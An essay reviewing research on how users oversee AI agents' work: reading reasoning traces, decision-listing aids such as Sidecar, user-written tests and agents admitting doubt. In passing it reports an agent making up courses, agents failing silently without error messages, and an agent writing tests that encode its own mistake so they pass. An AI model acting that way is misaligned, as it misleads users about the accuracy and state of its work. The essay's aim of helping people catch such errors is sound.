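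*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. This is surprising, since newcomers are the least likely to know how a change affects the rest of the program. When nobody else reviews the code, any understanding of it has to come from the person who asked the agent to write it.

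### Reading the agent's record

The fullest account of an agent's work is usually its reasoning trace or log, a running record of what it considered and did. A trace can reveal a mistake in time to stop it. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, and one had noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most of the interviewees described traces as hard to read, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing."

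Wordy reasoning traces can impair users' performance and make them poor judges of how well they have done, according to research by Fernandes and others cited by Pu and colleagues. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. Even a patient reader may miss a silent defect, because a trace records what the agent considered and won't mention refunds, for example, if the agent never thought about them.

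Newcomers find logs particularly hard to follow. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used agents try one of two commercial products to plan holidays, make slides and work out how to spend a budget. Participants struggled to find the important steps in dense, uniform text. Fourteen ran into at least one error in the agent's operation. When one of the agents failed, it generally froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that it had failed. One user thought their own ignorance of the product might be to blame.

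A summary is quicker to read than a log, but the agent decides what goes into it. The summaries in Balepur's experiment did not bring the agent users up to the level of the students who wrote their own code. The experiment did not compare agents with and without summaries, so the summaries may have helped a little. They would probably help more if each claim linked to the relevant lines of code, since readers could then check the claims that matter without reading everything.

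### Reading decisions back during the wait

Users can also learn about an agent's choices while it is still working. In radio communication, people repeat an instruction back so the speaker can correct a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. Pu and colleagues built a similar aid called Sidecar. It appears beside the agent's chat and, among other suggestions, lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified. If the user asks for a tool to organise a shared meal, Sidecar might show the formula the agent has chosen for the number of dishes.

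In a test of Sidecar, 16 employees of a large technology company built small web tools or made short videos with and without it. A typical wait lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab without Sidecar and 13% with it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their feeling of being involved in the agent's work rose from 3.5 to 5.0, but mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.0.

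Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One of them said that without Sidecar they had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. If an agent reported "refunds treated like cancellations" in the billing task, even someone who can't program might spot the defect. But this works only if the software detects that the agent has made a choice, and a simple mistake might never appear on the list.

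The decisions also have to suit the reader. A designer with no coding background saw real gaps in an algorithm but had deliberately left such matters to the agent, and would have preferred to hear about spacing and fonts. Another participant was still following up the last suggestion when new ones arrived. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people with Sidecar caught more errors or could explain the result better, so the higher ratings for involvement need the same caution as other self-ratings.

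### Tests and admissions of doubt

Testing a particular requirement is the best-supported way to check an agent's finished work, although nobody has yet studied it as an aid. When participants in *Looks Fine to Me* produced evidence that exposed a silent defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 attempts. More skilled participants may have chosen better tests, so teaching everyone to write such tests might help less than this figure suggests.

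Users can ask the agent to write the tests, as some participants did, but the agent may repeat its own misunderstanding in them. If it wrote code that ignores refunds, it may also write a test that expects a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund to owe $50, and the test will pass. Users can avoid this by supplying the expected answer themselves, which in this case requires knowing about billing but not Python.

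Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could show what a passed check establishes and highlight requirements that no test covers. In the billing task, such a tool might list approved charges and cancellations as tested and refunds as untested. This would help with the step where most participants failed, because they would no longer have to think of refunds themselves.

Some of the newcomers whom Shome and colleagues observed wanted agents to admit what they don't know. One agent had made up courses, and the user would have preferred it to say "I don't know" or point to a better source. Jessie Chen's transparency scheme also calls for showing uncertainty. Shome and colleagues did not test agents that admit what they don't know.

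An agent's warnings about its own work are useful only if they mark the parts that are actually wrong. An agent that was wrongly confident about refunds would give no warning, and one that expressed doubt about everything would teach users to skip its warnings. The method of *Looks Fine to Me* could be used to test this. Researchers could plant silent defects, have the agent mark the parts it is least sure of for half the participants, and count how many defects each half fixes.
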